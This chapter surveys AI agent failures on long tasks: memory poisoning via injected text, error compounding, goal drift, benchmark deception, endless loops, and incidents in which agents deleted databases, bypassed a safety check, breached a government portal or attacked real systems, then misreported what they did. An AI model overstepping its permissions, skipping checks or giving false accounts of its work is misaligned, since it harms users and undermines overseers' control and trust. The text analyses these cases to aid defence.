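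In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested two popular agents, OpenClaw and Nous Research's free agent Hermes, with 3,240 cases of harmful text in material such as emails, files and web pages. Averaged over both agents, the text got into memory in 50% of cases, and in 41% of those cases it changed what the agent did in a later session.

Hermes saved the text in 67% of cases and OpenClaw in 34%. Once saved, the text affected a later session in 65% of cases with Hermes and 17% with OpenClaw. Overall, text from an outside source affected the agent's later behaviour in about 43% of cases with Hermes and 5% with OpenClaw. Both agents used gpt-oss-120b, so the model doesn't explain the difference. A newer model might lower both figures.

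Dash and colleagues attribute the gap to how the two systems are designed. Hermes saves information more readily and puts its stored memory into the system prompt at the start of every session. In their account, OpenClaw retrieves memories only when the model calls a search tool. But OpenClaw also loads MEMORY.md automatically in private chats, so its advantage may depend on which file a false entry is saved in.

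The features that made Hermes easier to poison also make memory useful. Keeping Mia's allergy in the model's input at all times helps protect her, but the same design would also keep a false entry there in every session. A system that saves little and searches only when asked would limit the damage but be more likely to miss the allergy.

Prompt-injection filters help only partly. The best of the four that Dash and colleagues tried caught 68% of the harmful texts and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless ones. It caught 84% of the harmful texts with recognisable commands but only 43% of those that resembled ordinary facts or records of past work. This weakness is hard to fix because a false statement about a company's procedures can look exactly like a true one. Retraining two of the filters on examples of memory poisoning, and adapting a third, brought modest gains at best.

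They recommend checking text before the agent saves it. A harness could narrowly define what the agent may store, record where each entry came from, and keep text from outside sources separate from what the user said. An entry recorded as a user preference but taken from a web page would then stand out, even if its wording looked innocent. They did not test these measures, although OpenClaw's results suggest that saving less helps.

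Compaction needs the same care because it is one of the ways text enters long-term memory. Besides dropping the user's rule, a summary can turn a stranger's suggestion into a new rule, for example by changing "a website recommends this supplier" to "use this supplier".

The remedies for lost rules could make this worse, because a harness that reinserts rules after every compaction would also reinsert a false one, making it more likely to take effect. The small model that Wang and colleagues use to collect rules avoids part of the danger by taking them only from the user's messages, never from tool results. But people often paste emails and documents into their messages, and the model would then have to work out which words are the user's own.

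## How errors accumulate and why some loops never stop

An agent can keep all its instructions and still fail on a long run, because every extra step is another chance to make a mistake. In the simplest model of this, each step succeeds with probability p regardless of what came before, and one error ruins the run. A run of n steps then succeeds with probability

P = pⁿ

If each step succeeds independently with probability p, an agent completes a 100-step run without error about 37% of the time when p = 0.99 and about 90% of the time when p = 0.999.

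Checking each step can help almost as much as using a better model. Suppose an agent makes errors in 1% of the steps in a 100-step run, and a test catches nine in ten of them and makes the agent try again. If every retry succeeds, only 0.1% of steps still go wrong, and the run succeeds 90% of the time. If half the retries fail, it succeeds 58% of the time. If the agent repeats the same mistake on every retry, the success rate is 37%, the same as without the test.

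Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to find the number of steps H at which the chance of success has fallen to s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error. At 99.9% accuracy this rises to 693 steps, and at 99.99% to 6,931. The increase from 99% to 99.9% would hardly show in a test of single steps, but it makes runs ten times as long feasible. Sinha and colleagues conclude that progress can look slow on short tests while the length of task a model can finish grows quickly.

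### Errors that an agent can repair

The formula overestimates the risk of failure when the work can be checked. For example, Sumner's agents fixed about 16,000 compiler errors while moving Bun to Rust.

A larger project is even harder to reconcile with the formula. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, Claude Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 subagents for eight days and produced a working operating system that boots on a laptop. If 1,000 subagents took only 100 steps each, and each step had a 99.99% chance of being correct, the chance of finishing without an error would be about 1 in 22,000. The agents almost certainly made many mistakes and repaired them, since part of their job was to test and review the code.

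The research group METR has tracked the length of software and research tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take people. This length doubled roughly every seven months between 2019 and early 2025. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) reports that METR credits the growth mainly to better reliability and error recovery, and less to reasoning or tool use alone.

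*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) found that even in fully predictable environments, agents that chose one step at a time rarely recovered from an early wrong turn. Agents that compared where different choices would lead before acting recovered much more often.

The formula fits best when errors go unnoticed or cannot be reversed. An agent can correct a misspelt function name after the compiler rejects it, but it cannot take back an email it has sent to the wrong person.

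### Errors that lead to more errors

The formula also assumes that one mistake doesn't make the next more likely. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needs no planning. They gave models a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. Each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. If the first two words are "apple" (12) and "chair" (−30), the correct totals are 12 and −18.

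Nearly all the models got the first step right, but even the best of the smaller open-weight models, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no errors by turn 15. If it had been 99% accurate at every turn, that chance would have been 86%. The models could look up numbers and add them almost perfectly as separate tasks, but they struggled to do both while keeping track of the total.

The researchers then rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share of them was wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a step as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy still fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, an effect the paper calls self-conditioning.

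Long input explains only part of the decline. Models with more than 200 billion weights were nearly perfect at turn 100 when their history contained no errors, but they too got worse as the share of errors in it rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because models are trained to predict likely text, and a series of wrong answers is likely to be followed by another.

Self-conditioning makes recovery harder, but it can't lower the chance of a flawless run, because it begins only after the first mistake. Suppose an agent makes its first mistake halfway through a 100-step run. If its error rate stays at 1%, it will make an average of 0.5 more mistakes in the remaining 50 steps. If the rate rises to 10%, it will make an average of five.

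Reasoning models, which write out their working before answering, did much better. With reasoning turned on, Qwen3's accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because reinforcement learning had trained the model to get the right result and not just to continue the text. Its written reasoning also didn't refer back to its earlier answers.

Reasoning also let models do far more in a single reply. With at least 80% accuracy, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers and Claude 4 Sonnet could add 432, while the large models tested without written reasoning could add no more than six. These are all 2025 models. Today's flagship models reason by default, so self-conditioning in this simple form is probably a smaller problem now.

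Real agents have more ways to build on a mistake, such as reading back a faulty file they wrote earlier. Sinha and colleagues looked through notes on failed runs from three agent benchmarks and judged that between 20% and 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning. The estimate is loose because it is often unclear in these tasks which step was wrong.

Telling the Gemma models to check their own work helped at first, but the extra text filled their context windows sooner. The same instruction hardly improved Qwen3's reasoning models, partly because they made arithmetic mistakes while checking. Showing a model only its most recent turns worked better, but the task was to keep a running total, a special case in which the last answer contains everything the model needs.

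*LEAD*, a March 2026 follow-up on other puzzles with many simple steps, reports that splitting a task into isolated steps improved reliability more than just cutting old text from the context. This supports giving each agent one small job, as in Osmani's version of the Ralph loop, although a job that depends on earlier decisions is harder to isolate.

Realistic tasks also require planning. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) analysed more than 3,100 runs by versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4 in four domains. As tasks got longer, bad plans and forgotten information came to account for most failures. Sinha and colleagues supplied the plan in their experiment, so it could not reveal planning errors.

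### Drift from the assigned goal

An agent can also carry out each step competently while moving away from its goal. Researchers call this goal drift. It can happen even when the goal is still in the context, so it is a separate problem from compaction deleting an instruction.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put agents in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt set one goal, either maximising profit or minimising carbon emissions, and the two goals required buying different shares. Each step represented three months, and in each one the agent received market data and could trade. It also received news stories and emails from colleagues and investors that supported the other goal but never instructed it to adopt that goal.

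All four models, from 2024, drifted to some degree. They drifted significantly less when told that the assigned goal was their "one and only goal" and that they should ignore the other goal. With that prompt, the best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models. They measured drift at step t as

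Dₜ = 0.5 − 0.5 × (G − O) / T

Here G is the money in shares that fit the assigned goal, O is the money in shares that fit the opposing goal, and T is the total budget. An agent that puts $80 million of a $100 million budget into shares that fit its assigned goal and $20 million into shares that fit the opposing goal scores 0.2. A score of 0 means no drift, and 1 means the agent has put the whole budget into shares that fit the opposing goal.

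Over 30 steps under pressure to abandon profit, the newer models showed essentially no drift. Only GPT-4o-mini, an older model included for comparison, drifted. The researchers then had each newer model continue, for ten steps, a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had resisted the same pressure on their own, mostly made the drift worse. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal.

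In another version, the agent had to minimise emissions temporarily and then switch to profit. GPT-4o-mini ran the temporary phase and the ten steps after it, and then a newer model took over. Most of the newer models correctly identified profit as the current goal and invested new money accordingly, but didn't sell the low-emission shares they had inherited. After the longest temporary phase, only GPT-5.1 consistently corrected the whole portfolio within ten steps.

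The same thing could happen when a harness passes a cheap model's unfinished work to a stronger one. The stronger model gets the right goal, but also a long record of work towards another goal.

The evidence is limited because each trading experiment used ten runs per model, and results varied a lot between runs. Clearer instructions also removed some of the apparent drift. GPT-5-mini followed its goal consistently only when the prompt stated that the budget included shares already in the portfolio. Taking over another model's work had a different effect in a second simulation, where agents prioritized patients in an emergency room, so the size of the effect in trading may not hold for other tasks.

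### A year of running a vending machine

Business simulations test many of these problems together. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, February 2025), an agent runs a simulated vending machine. It starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee, orders stock by email, sets prices and collects the takings. It sees only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, but it can store notes and search them by embedding.

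Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average net worth of $2,218 at the end of a run, compared with $844 for a person who tried the task once for five hours. But in its worst run, Sonnet sold nothing. It acted as if its orders had arrived when they had not, so its attempts to restock the machine failed. It then announced that the business had closed, and when the daily fee was still charged to its account, it tried to contact the FBI.

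Every model had runs that went off course like this and rarely recovered. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between these failures and the moment the context window filled up, which suggests that lost text wasn't the main cause. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) contrasts the large differences between runs with a smooth decline. These differences alone would fit the simple formula, since luck determines when the first error occurs, but the formula doesn't capture how much errors differ in importance. Sonnet's best run survived some poor stock management, while its worst run ended because of one false belief about a delivery.

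Andon Labs, Backlund and Petersson's company, has since replaced the test with a harder one. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* covers a full simulated year and between 3,000 and 6,000 messages. Suppliers may try to cheat the agent or go out of business, deliveries can arrive late, and customers demand refunds. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over several runs:

| Model | Developer | Final balance |
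|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | $16,484 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | $11,182 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | $10,537 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | $9,628 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | $9,235 |

The figures for Gemini 4 Carbon and Fable 5.2 come from 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report from mid-November. Those for GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Opus 5.5 come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). The table leaves out several models that scored between $9,000 and $11,000.

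These amounts aren't comparable with those from 2025, because the rules have changed. The change in how often the agents use their tools over time is more informative. In the original test, all the models used their tools much less after about 120 simulated days. According to Andon Labs, the best models now use them at a steady rate all year.

Most of the remaining gap seems to be in business skill. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in a year, nearly four times the best score, though this figure was calculated, not achieved by a person. Running more machines is also hard. *AutoVend* (2026) gave five agents a network of 20 machines with a shared warehouse, and four of them did worse than a program that restocked by fixed rules.

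Fable 5.2's result may be a poor measure of its ability to run a real business, because it recognised the test and recalled details of the original paper. It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and that complaints were exam questions. It placed only small orders, which didn't qualify for wholesale prices, so it paid about 40% more for the same goods. Andon Labs thinks this caution only partly explains the low score.

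A high balance doesn't mean an agent behaved well. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Opus 5.5 invented price histories to use against suppliers. The prompt told agents to maximise their balance, the only thing that would count, so the deception served that goal.

### Loops with no effective limit

A vending-machine run stops after a year, but some agents have no such limit. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines an infinite agentic loop as a failure in which a feedback path repeatedly triggers model calls, tools, other agents or workflow steps without an effective stopping condition. In a feedback path, the result of one pass starts another.

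A loop can have a stopping condition and still meet this definition. If a run ends only when the model stops requesting tools, as with Mia's party shopping list, its length depends entirely on the model's output. By contrast, a maximum of 50 calls applies regardless of what the model writes.

One project the researchers examined, LiteRAG, asks a model for a plan and retries until it gets a usable one. In simplified form, the code does this:

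```
success = false
while not success:
    answer = call the model for a plan
    try to read the answer as a plan
        if that works: success = true
        if that fails: ignore the error
    if the plan is rejected: success = false
```

If the model keeps returning badly formatted text, the loop keeps calling it, because nothing counts the attempts. The programmer evidently expected a good plan after a few attempts. A limit of five retries would fix the problem.

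In other loops, the conversation grows with each pass. When the model returns an empty answer, a virtual assistant published by Nvidia adds "Respond with a real output" to the conversation and calls the model again, also without a limit. If such a loop adds 1,000 tokens per pass, the model will have read about 125 million tokens after 500 passes. At OpenAI's current prices for GPT-6.2 Astra, that costs about $1,000 without caching and $55 with it.

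To find such loops, Hou and colleagues built a program that examines an agent's code without running it. The program maps how model calls, tools and stored messages lead to one another, and looks for circular paths that can repeat a costly action or keep adding text. It then checks whether a limit covers the whole path. For example, if an inner agent is limited to ten turns but an outer loop can restart it forever, the total number of turns has no limit.

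The researchers scanned 6,549 Python projects built with eight common agent frameworks. The program found 340 suspicious loops, and GPT-5.5 reduced these to 74 reports. Two of the researchers then reviewed each report and confirmed 68 cases in 47 projects:

| Pattern | Confirmed cases |
|---|---|
| Retrying after an error without a limit | 17 |
| Repeated tool calls without a limit | 16 |
| Conversations between agents without a turn limit | 14 |
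| Circular workflows without an effective limit | 9 |
| Messages that restart the process that produced them | 7 |
| Agents that restart through delegation or evaluation | 5 |

Reviewers confirmed code that could loop without limit in only 0.7% of the projects, but the true share is probably higher. The researchers' program missed seven cases that they found by comparing its results with those of other methods. It also left out loops that make no progress for reasons that aren't visible in the code, such as an agent rephrasing the same failed search. The reviewers did not establish that any of the confirmed loops had actually run forever.

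Most of the frameworks already offer ways to limit a run, but developers leave them out, switch them off or apply them to the wrong part of the program. An outsider could exploit this by sending a request that makes the agent keep retrying at its owner's expense.

### Conversations and scripts that kept running

In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues looked for failures in agents that were already running. Twenty researchers spent two weeks interacting with OpenClaw agents that had email accounts, Discord chat and control of their own virtual machines. In one case study, a person who didn't own the agents tried four times to get them into endless loops.

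A person first made a harmless request, asking an agent called Ash to watch its own files until they stopped changing. Ash waited about three minutes, found no more changes and stopped.

The person then asked Ash to write the time of each check into a file and to monitor whether the file went out of date. Ash started two background scripts, one to update the file and one to watch it, and reported "Setup Complete!" Neither script had a stopping condition. When the person asked about doing the same for ten files, Ash warned about wasting resources but left the scripts running and offered to build a larger version.

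A limit on the agent's own steps would not have stopped those scripts. Ash's run had started them, and the operating system kept executing them after the run ended. Someone who looked only at the conversation would have seen a short, finished task.

For the third attempt, the person asked Ash to compare notes with another agent, Flux. Flux mistook its own earlier messages for those of a second copy of itself and began posting its source code to compare the two copies. Flux realized its mistake and ended the conversation after about six minutes.

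In the final attempt, the person told both agents to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. The exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. The agents designed a protocol for coordinating agents, which nobody had requested, and Flux set up a scheduled job to check indefinitely for new messages from Ash.

The agents were following their instructions, which required a reply to every message and set no stopping point. The conversation's 60,000 input tokens cost about 50 cents at $8 per million, but the same instructions could cost far more with faster replies or longer messages. A loop can also be hard to recognise from outside. The researchers designed this case study after an owner panicked at an apparently endless exchange and shut down Flux, then learned that a person had been prompting the agents every few messages.

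### Repetition, wrong work and false success

People often describe any long failed run as an agent stuck in a loop, but different failures leave different signs. Suppose Mia's mother asks an agent to book a hall for the party:

| Outcome | What the agent does | Signs in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Sends the same search 40 times | The same actions and results recur |
| Steady work on the wrong thing | Compares halls in the wrong town | Each step is new and seems to succeed |
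| False success | Reports a booking although the form returned an error | The final message contradicts an earlier result |

Repetition is the easiest failure to detect, because software can compare each action with the previous ones. AutoGPT often failed this way, and a step limit at least caps the cost. But repeated actions aren't always a fault. An agent that checks every hour whether a hall is available is doing its job, even if it gets the same answer 20 times.

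An agent working steadily on the wrong thing can pass a check for repeated actions, because each action differs from the last. More time and a larger budget would only produce more of the wrong work. In the trading experiments, agents that inherited a drifting portfolio kept making valid trades. A count of completed steps gives a misleading impression of progress, so someone has to compare the work with the original request.

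A false report of success ends the run early, so neither a step limit nor a loop detector will catch it. Shapira and colleagues describe agents that reported deleting confidential information while the data remained accessible. Those agents used Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, but newer models also give incomplete reports. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that both of these models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. Such an omission isn't always a false claim of success, but it can have the same effect on someone who reads only the final message. The user can be certain the task was done only by checking the result directly.

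## How agents exceed their instructions and cause damage

An agent that repeats the same search 40 times mostly wastes money, but other agents have deleted a company's database or broken into strangers' computers while working on their assigned tasks. In many of these cases, the agent meets an obstacle, treats removing it as part of the task, finds a permission that nobody meant it to use, and then takes an irreversible action.

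Suppose a mother asks an agent to save some photos in the family folder, and the upload fails because the storage is full. The agent could stop and tell her. Instead, it finds the password for the storage account in an old note, logs in and deletes the largest folder, which holds the only copies of her daughter's baby pictures. Each step helps with the upload, and she never told the agent not to delete anything.

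Getting past obstacles also makes agents useful, as in Bun's move to Rust. An agent that stopped at every error could not run overnight. The danger comes from permissions, because a password or access key also works for purposes its owner never considered.

Anthropic keeps an internal log of agents exceeding their instructions. In one case, an agent got a login error partway through a task and began searching settings files for other access keys. In another, a safety check stopped an agent from releasing software, so the agent reran the command with an option that skips the check.

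### Four causes of dangerous actions

Anthropic's article on building auto mode gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. Each could explain the loss of the baby pictures:

- Overeagerness: the agent understands what the user wants but goes further than she would allow. It knows the pictures are hers and deletes them to make room.
- Honest mistake: the agent misjudges what its action will affect. It takes the folder for a duplicate.
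- Prompt injection: a file in the folder contains planted text telling the agent to delete everything.
- Misalignment: the agent is pursuing a goal of its own that the deletion serves.

The deleted folder looks the same in all four cases, so identifying the cause of a real incident requires checking what was in the agent's context and what it wrote before acting. Even then, the causes can overlap. In another case from Anthropic's log, a user asked an agent to "cancel my job", meaning a program running on a shared computer cluster. The agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. It may have mistaken someone else's job for the user's, but it was also overeager, because it could have asked which job the user meant.

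The incident with Summer Yue's inbox is hard to classify because nobody has established whether her instruction was still in the agent's context. None of the cases below is a clear example of prompt injection.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane, describes an incident on Friday 24 April 2026. Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. The agent found that a credential, a secret that a program uses to log in, did not match.

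The agent tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway, the cloud company that hosts PocketOS. It searched for an access key that would allow this and found one in a file unrelated to its task. (Railway calls these keys API tokens, which are different from the tokens a model reads.) PocketOS had created the key to add and remove web domains, and Crane did not know it could also delete storage.

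The agent then sent a single command. Railway's system ran it without requiring confirmation, and nine seconds later the live customer database was gone. The command also deleted the backups PocketOS relied on, because they were in the same volume.

Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but the most recent backup he could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those companies rebuild their schedules from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers had no account in the restored database, but the payment system was still billing them.

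Mahmoud Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, and it agrees with Crane's on the main events. The agent found a valid key on the user's machine, and Railway's system carried out the delete command immediately. Someone deleting the volume from Railway's website would have had 48 hours to change their mind, but the agent used an older route that lacked this delay. Railway has since added the delay to that route.

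Crane writes that Railway's keys can't be restricted by operation, environment or resource, so every key has full power. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offers keys limited to one workspace or one project, and that a project key can be limited to one environment. PocketOS's key had the widest scope available, though Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's setup process didn't make the choice obvious.

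Crane therefore seems to be wrong that no narrower key existed. However, Abdelwahab doesn't describe an ordinary key that can change domains but not delete storage, the restriction that would have mattered most here. A key limited to the live project might still have let the agent delete that project's database.

Reports also conflict on how much data PocketOS lost permanently. Techzine reported that the company could not fully recover the data from recent months, and The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’* described significant gaps. Both match Crane's first post, which he wrote about 30 hours after the deletion, before Railway knew whether it could help. According to Tom's Hardware, he posted on 27 April that Railway had recovered the data.

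Railway had kept separate disaster backups at another site, and Abdelwahab writes that PocketOS now has all its data back. Crane confirmed the recovery, which is stronger evidence than Railway's own account because he had publicly attacked the company and consulted lawyers. The loss appears to have been temporary, but for about three days rental companies had to work without three months of records.

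### Why the agent's confession is weak evidence

When Crane asked the agent to explain its actions, it wrote that it had guessed, without checking, that deleting a staging volume would affect only the staging environment, and that it had "violated every principle" it was given. Crane treats this as a confession, and many news reports quoted it.

The model wrote this explanation after the deletion, from an input that would have included Crane's question, the model's rules and the record of its actions. If the input also included reasoning the model had written before the deletion, the model could have drawn on that. Otherwise it had to infer a likely reason from its actions, as any reader of the log would. An angry question about a disaster is also likely to get an apology, whatever the cause.

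Some of the confession can be checked. Crane says the rules the agent quoted match Cursor's published instructions and his own project's rules. The agent says it did not read Railway's documentation before acting, and a log would show whether that is true. But a log can confirm that the agent "guessed" only if the agent wrote down that assumption at the time.

Anthropic has tested how much a model's account of itself depends on how the question is worded. In 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attacked real systems during a security test. Researchers later returned to various points in the record, inserted a question about whether the model's actions might do real harm, and had it answer. The model acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers to the ordinary question, and in 27% when the researchers described the question as a private note that the test's operators would not read.

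When the model conceded some chance of real harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, it withdrew the concession and insisted that everything around it was simulated. It stopped or cut back what it was doing in only 7%.

These results come from a different model and a different kind of task, so they don't show that the PocketOS confession is false. Researchers have more experience interpreting follow-up answers and written reasoning, so Anthropic still trusts these more than its newer methods. But the company also regrets that in July it relied on what Claude had written to say what Claude believed. Crane's agent may well have guessed, and its statement is a reason to check the log.

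### Replit and the rollback that worked

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was trying out a coding agent from Replit. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes and told the agent not to proceed without approval. The agent was working on the development version of his software but could also change the live database, so only his instructions protected it.

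Lemkin was at the keyboard and questioned the agent about the loss. It replied that it had panicked when database searches came back empty and had destroyed months of work. It also told him that a rollback, which restores an earlier version of the database, was impossible. In a post reproduced by LatestLY, he wrote that he tried one anyway and it worked. If he had believed the agent, he could have given up on data that Replit still had.

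Replit's agent had permission to delete live data and did so during a freeze. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and said it should never have been possible. The agent said empty searches set off the deletion, but its explanation is uncertain because it was wrong about the rollback. If the explanation is right, the case resembles PocketOS, where an agent also responded to an obstacle with a drastic fix.

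### A television season with a disputed cause

In October 2026 the Swedish broadcaster TV4 postponed a season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige* from 22 November to 2027, because the finished edit had disappeared. Anonymous sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that the production company, Mastiff, had given an AI agent access to its server, and that the agent had deleted the whole season.

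TV4 changed its explanation during the day, according to The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*. The channel first blamed a technical fault and said it knew nothing about any AI involvement. Its programme director, Mia Lindqvist, then said that no AI agent had acted on its own and that the main problem was a failed backup. That afternoon, TV4 announced that its investigation had found that "the human factor" at Mastiff, not AI, was responsible. Mastiff's chief executive declined to comment.

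Both accounts could be partly true, since someone might call giving an agent too much access human error. TV4 has an interest in how the story sounds and has not published its investigation. But Aftonbladet's sources are anonymous, and nobody has said what task the agent had or who first noticed that the files were missing. It is reasonable to treat the report as unconfirmed.

The damage is undisputed. Digital Trends' *A TV show's entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* notes that the raw footage survived, so editors can rebuild the season, but Aftonbladet's source put the lost work at several hundred days. A separate backup limited PocketOS's loss to a few days of disruption, but Mastiff's backup failed, so the work is gone regardless of who or what deleted it.

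### The OpenAI agent in a Medicare portal

Somebody soon noticed the deletions, but an agent that breaks into a system without damaging it can go unnoticed for much longer. In June 2026, OpenAI ran an internal test in which an agent had to research public spending on medicines in Australia. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from documents the government gave to parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get unpublished data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it turned to a website with statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. It found a flaw that let it send commands to the server without an account or password.

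This agent had not been given a key and exploited a security flaw to get in, whereas the PocketOS agent misused a valid key. It read parts of the site's program files and settings, listed other files, and wrote a small test file to the server. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal agents* reports that the agent also saw unpublished aggregate statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records, deleted anything or kept a way back in.

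The government's systems never detected the intrusion. OpenAI found it nearly eight weeks later, by 12 August, while reviewing billions of past runs. The company took another four weeks to report it, and told ITPro that it spent the time validating and investigating the facts. On 10 September it emailed a public tip-off address at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Staff first looked at the email about 36 hours later.

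According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the situation "obviously unacceptable" and ordered an investigation, including into why the government had missed the breach. The known harm is small compared with ordinary data breaches in Australia, which have exposed millions of people's records. More worryingly, the site's owner did not learn of the flaw for twelve weeks, during which anyone could have used it.

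This looks like a case of overeagerness, because the agent's task was to find figures and it kept looking after a refusal. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* describes the agent as not taking no for an answer. But OpenAI hasn't published the agent's reasoning, so nobody outside the company can rule out that the agent mistook the server for something it was allowed to use.

### Claude in misconfigured security tests

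Anthropic has published a long analysis of how Claude models came to attack real companies. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a test machine and retrieve hidden text. Anthropic had told them they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises. The prompts also did not limit where Claude could look.

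Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three incidents in July. In September the company added a fourth, which had happened in January:

| Model | How it came to attack real systems | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It was unable to abort its task | Broke into outside systems |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company shared the fictional target's name | Copied credentials and user data, deleted records |
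| Claude Mythos 5 | It needed a public website to carry out its plan | Published a malicious program that 15 outside systems installed |
| Internal research model | Its test machine had shut down after 24 hours | Broke into neighbouring systems and stopped after recognising a real company |

Mythos 5 had read that employees at the fictional company would install a certain software package, which did not yet exist on PyPI, the public site for Python packages. It planned to publish a malicious package under that name. To do so, it needed a PyPI account, which required an email address, which in turn required a phone number. It looked for cryptocurrency to pay for the number but failed, and eventually found a free email service that PyPI accepted.

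PyPI removed the package within an hour. Anthropic believes that all 15 systems belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them. One of those systems exposed its credentials, and Claude used them to enter that company's live database.

Anthropic began reviewing old runs on 23 July because OpenAI had just disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Anthropic first noticed an incident the next day, although the earliest of the first three dated from April. None of the organisations it managed to reach in July had noticed anything. The fourth incident went undetected for about seven months.

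In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because Claude had been told something false about its surroundings. By September, Anthropic had changed its mind. It described two forms of misalignment, biased reasoning and recklessness, and was most concerned about Mythos 5.

The main evidence for bias comes from showing separate copies of Mythos 5 one result at a time, without the rest of the run. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system, but during the run the model clearly recognised such signs in only 1% of its actions. Evidently it could tell real systems from simulated ones, but did so far less often in the middle of a task that depended on the answer.

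The researchers also restarted the run from points shortly before harmful actions and added a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped at once in 90% of cases when the reminder was the last thing in its context, but stopped in only 40% when three of its own turns came after it. So an instruction can lose much of its effect within a few steps.

The research model's case suggests that agents sometimes overreach because they have no approved way to give up. When its test machine shut down, the task became impossible, but the instructions included no way to end the run. Anthropic replayed the run from about that point and gave the model a command for abandoning an impossible task without penalty. In every replay, the model gave up within four turns.

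These findings don't fit neatly into the four causes. Anthropic's article on auto mode describes a misaligned model as one that pursues a goal of its own, but the September analysis found no such goal. The models only tried to finish the exercise. Their behaviour is closer to overeagerness, made worse by a false instruction and a tendency to explain away evidence against it. Anthropic now calls that tendency "misalignment" too, so the word can refer to very different problems.

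The behaviour may also be rarer in everyday use, because the models had been told to attack a target and were running without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its products. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is unsure how well these figures predict behaviour outside a simulation.

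TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) lists similar incidents at other companies. A Meta model entered another company's systems during a test, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 used an unintended internet connection to look up the answers to its exercise.

### What incident reports leave out

None of these cases shows how often agents cause damage. An agent that deletes a company's database makes the news, while one that finishes its work overnight doesn't, and nobody has a count of the uneventful runs. Ten known disasters in 10,000 runs would be alarming, but the risk per run would be a thousand times smaller if there had been 10 million runs.

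Anthropic's July review is unusual in reporting the total number of runs. It found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. This rate doesn't apply to ordinary work because the runs were hacking exercises, and it doesn't show how many of them had an open connection. The first search also missed a set of transcripts, including the one with the fourth incident. A later search of roughly 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe, but software selected the 9.2 million that Claude examined, which were too many for a person to read in full.

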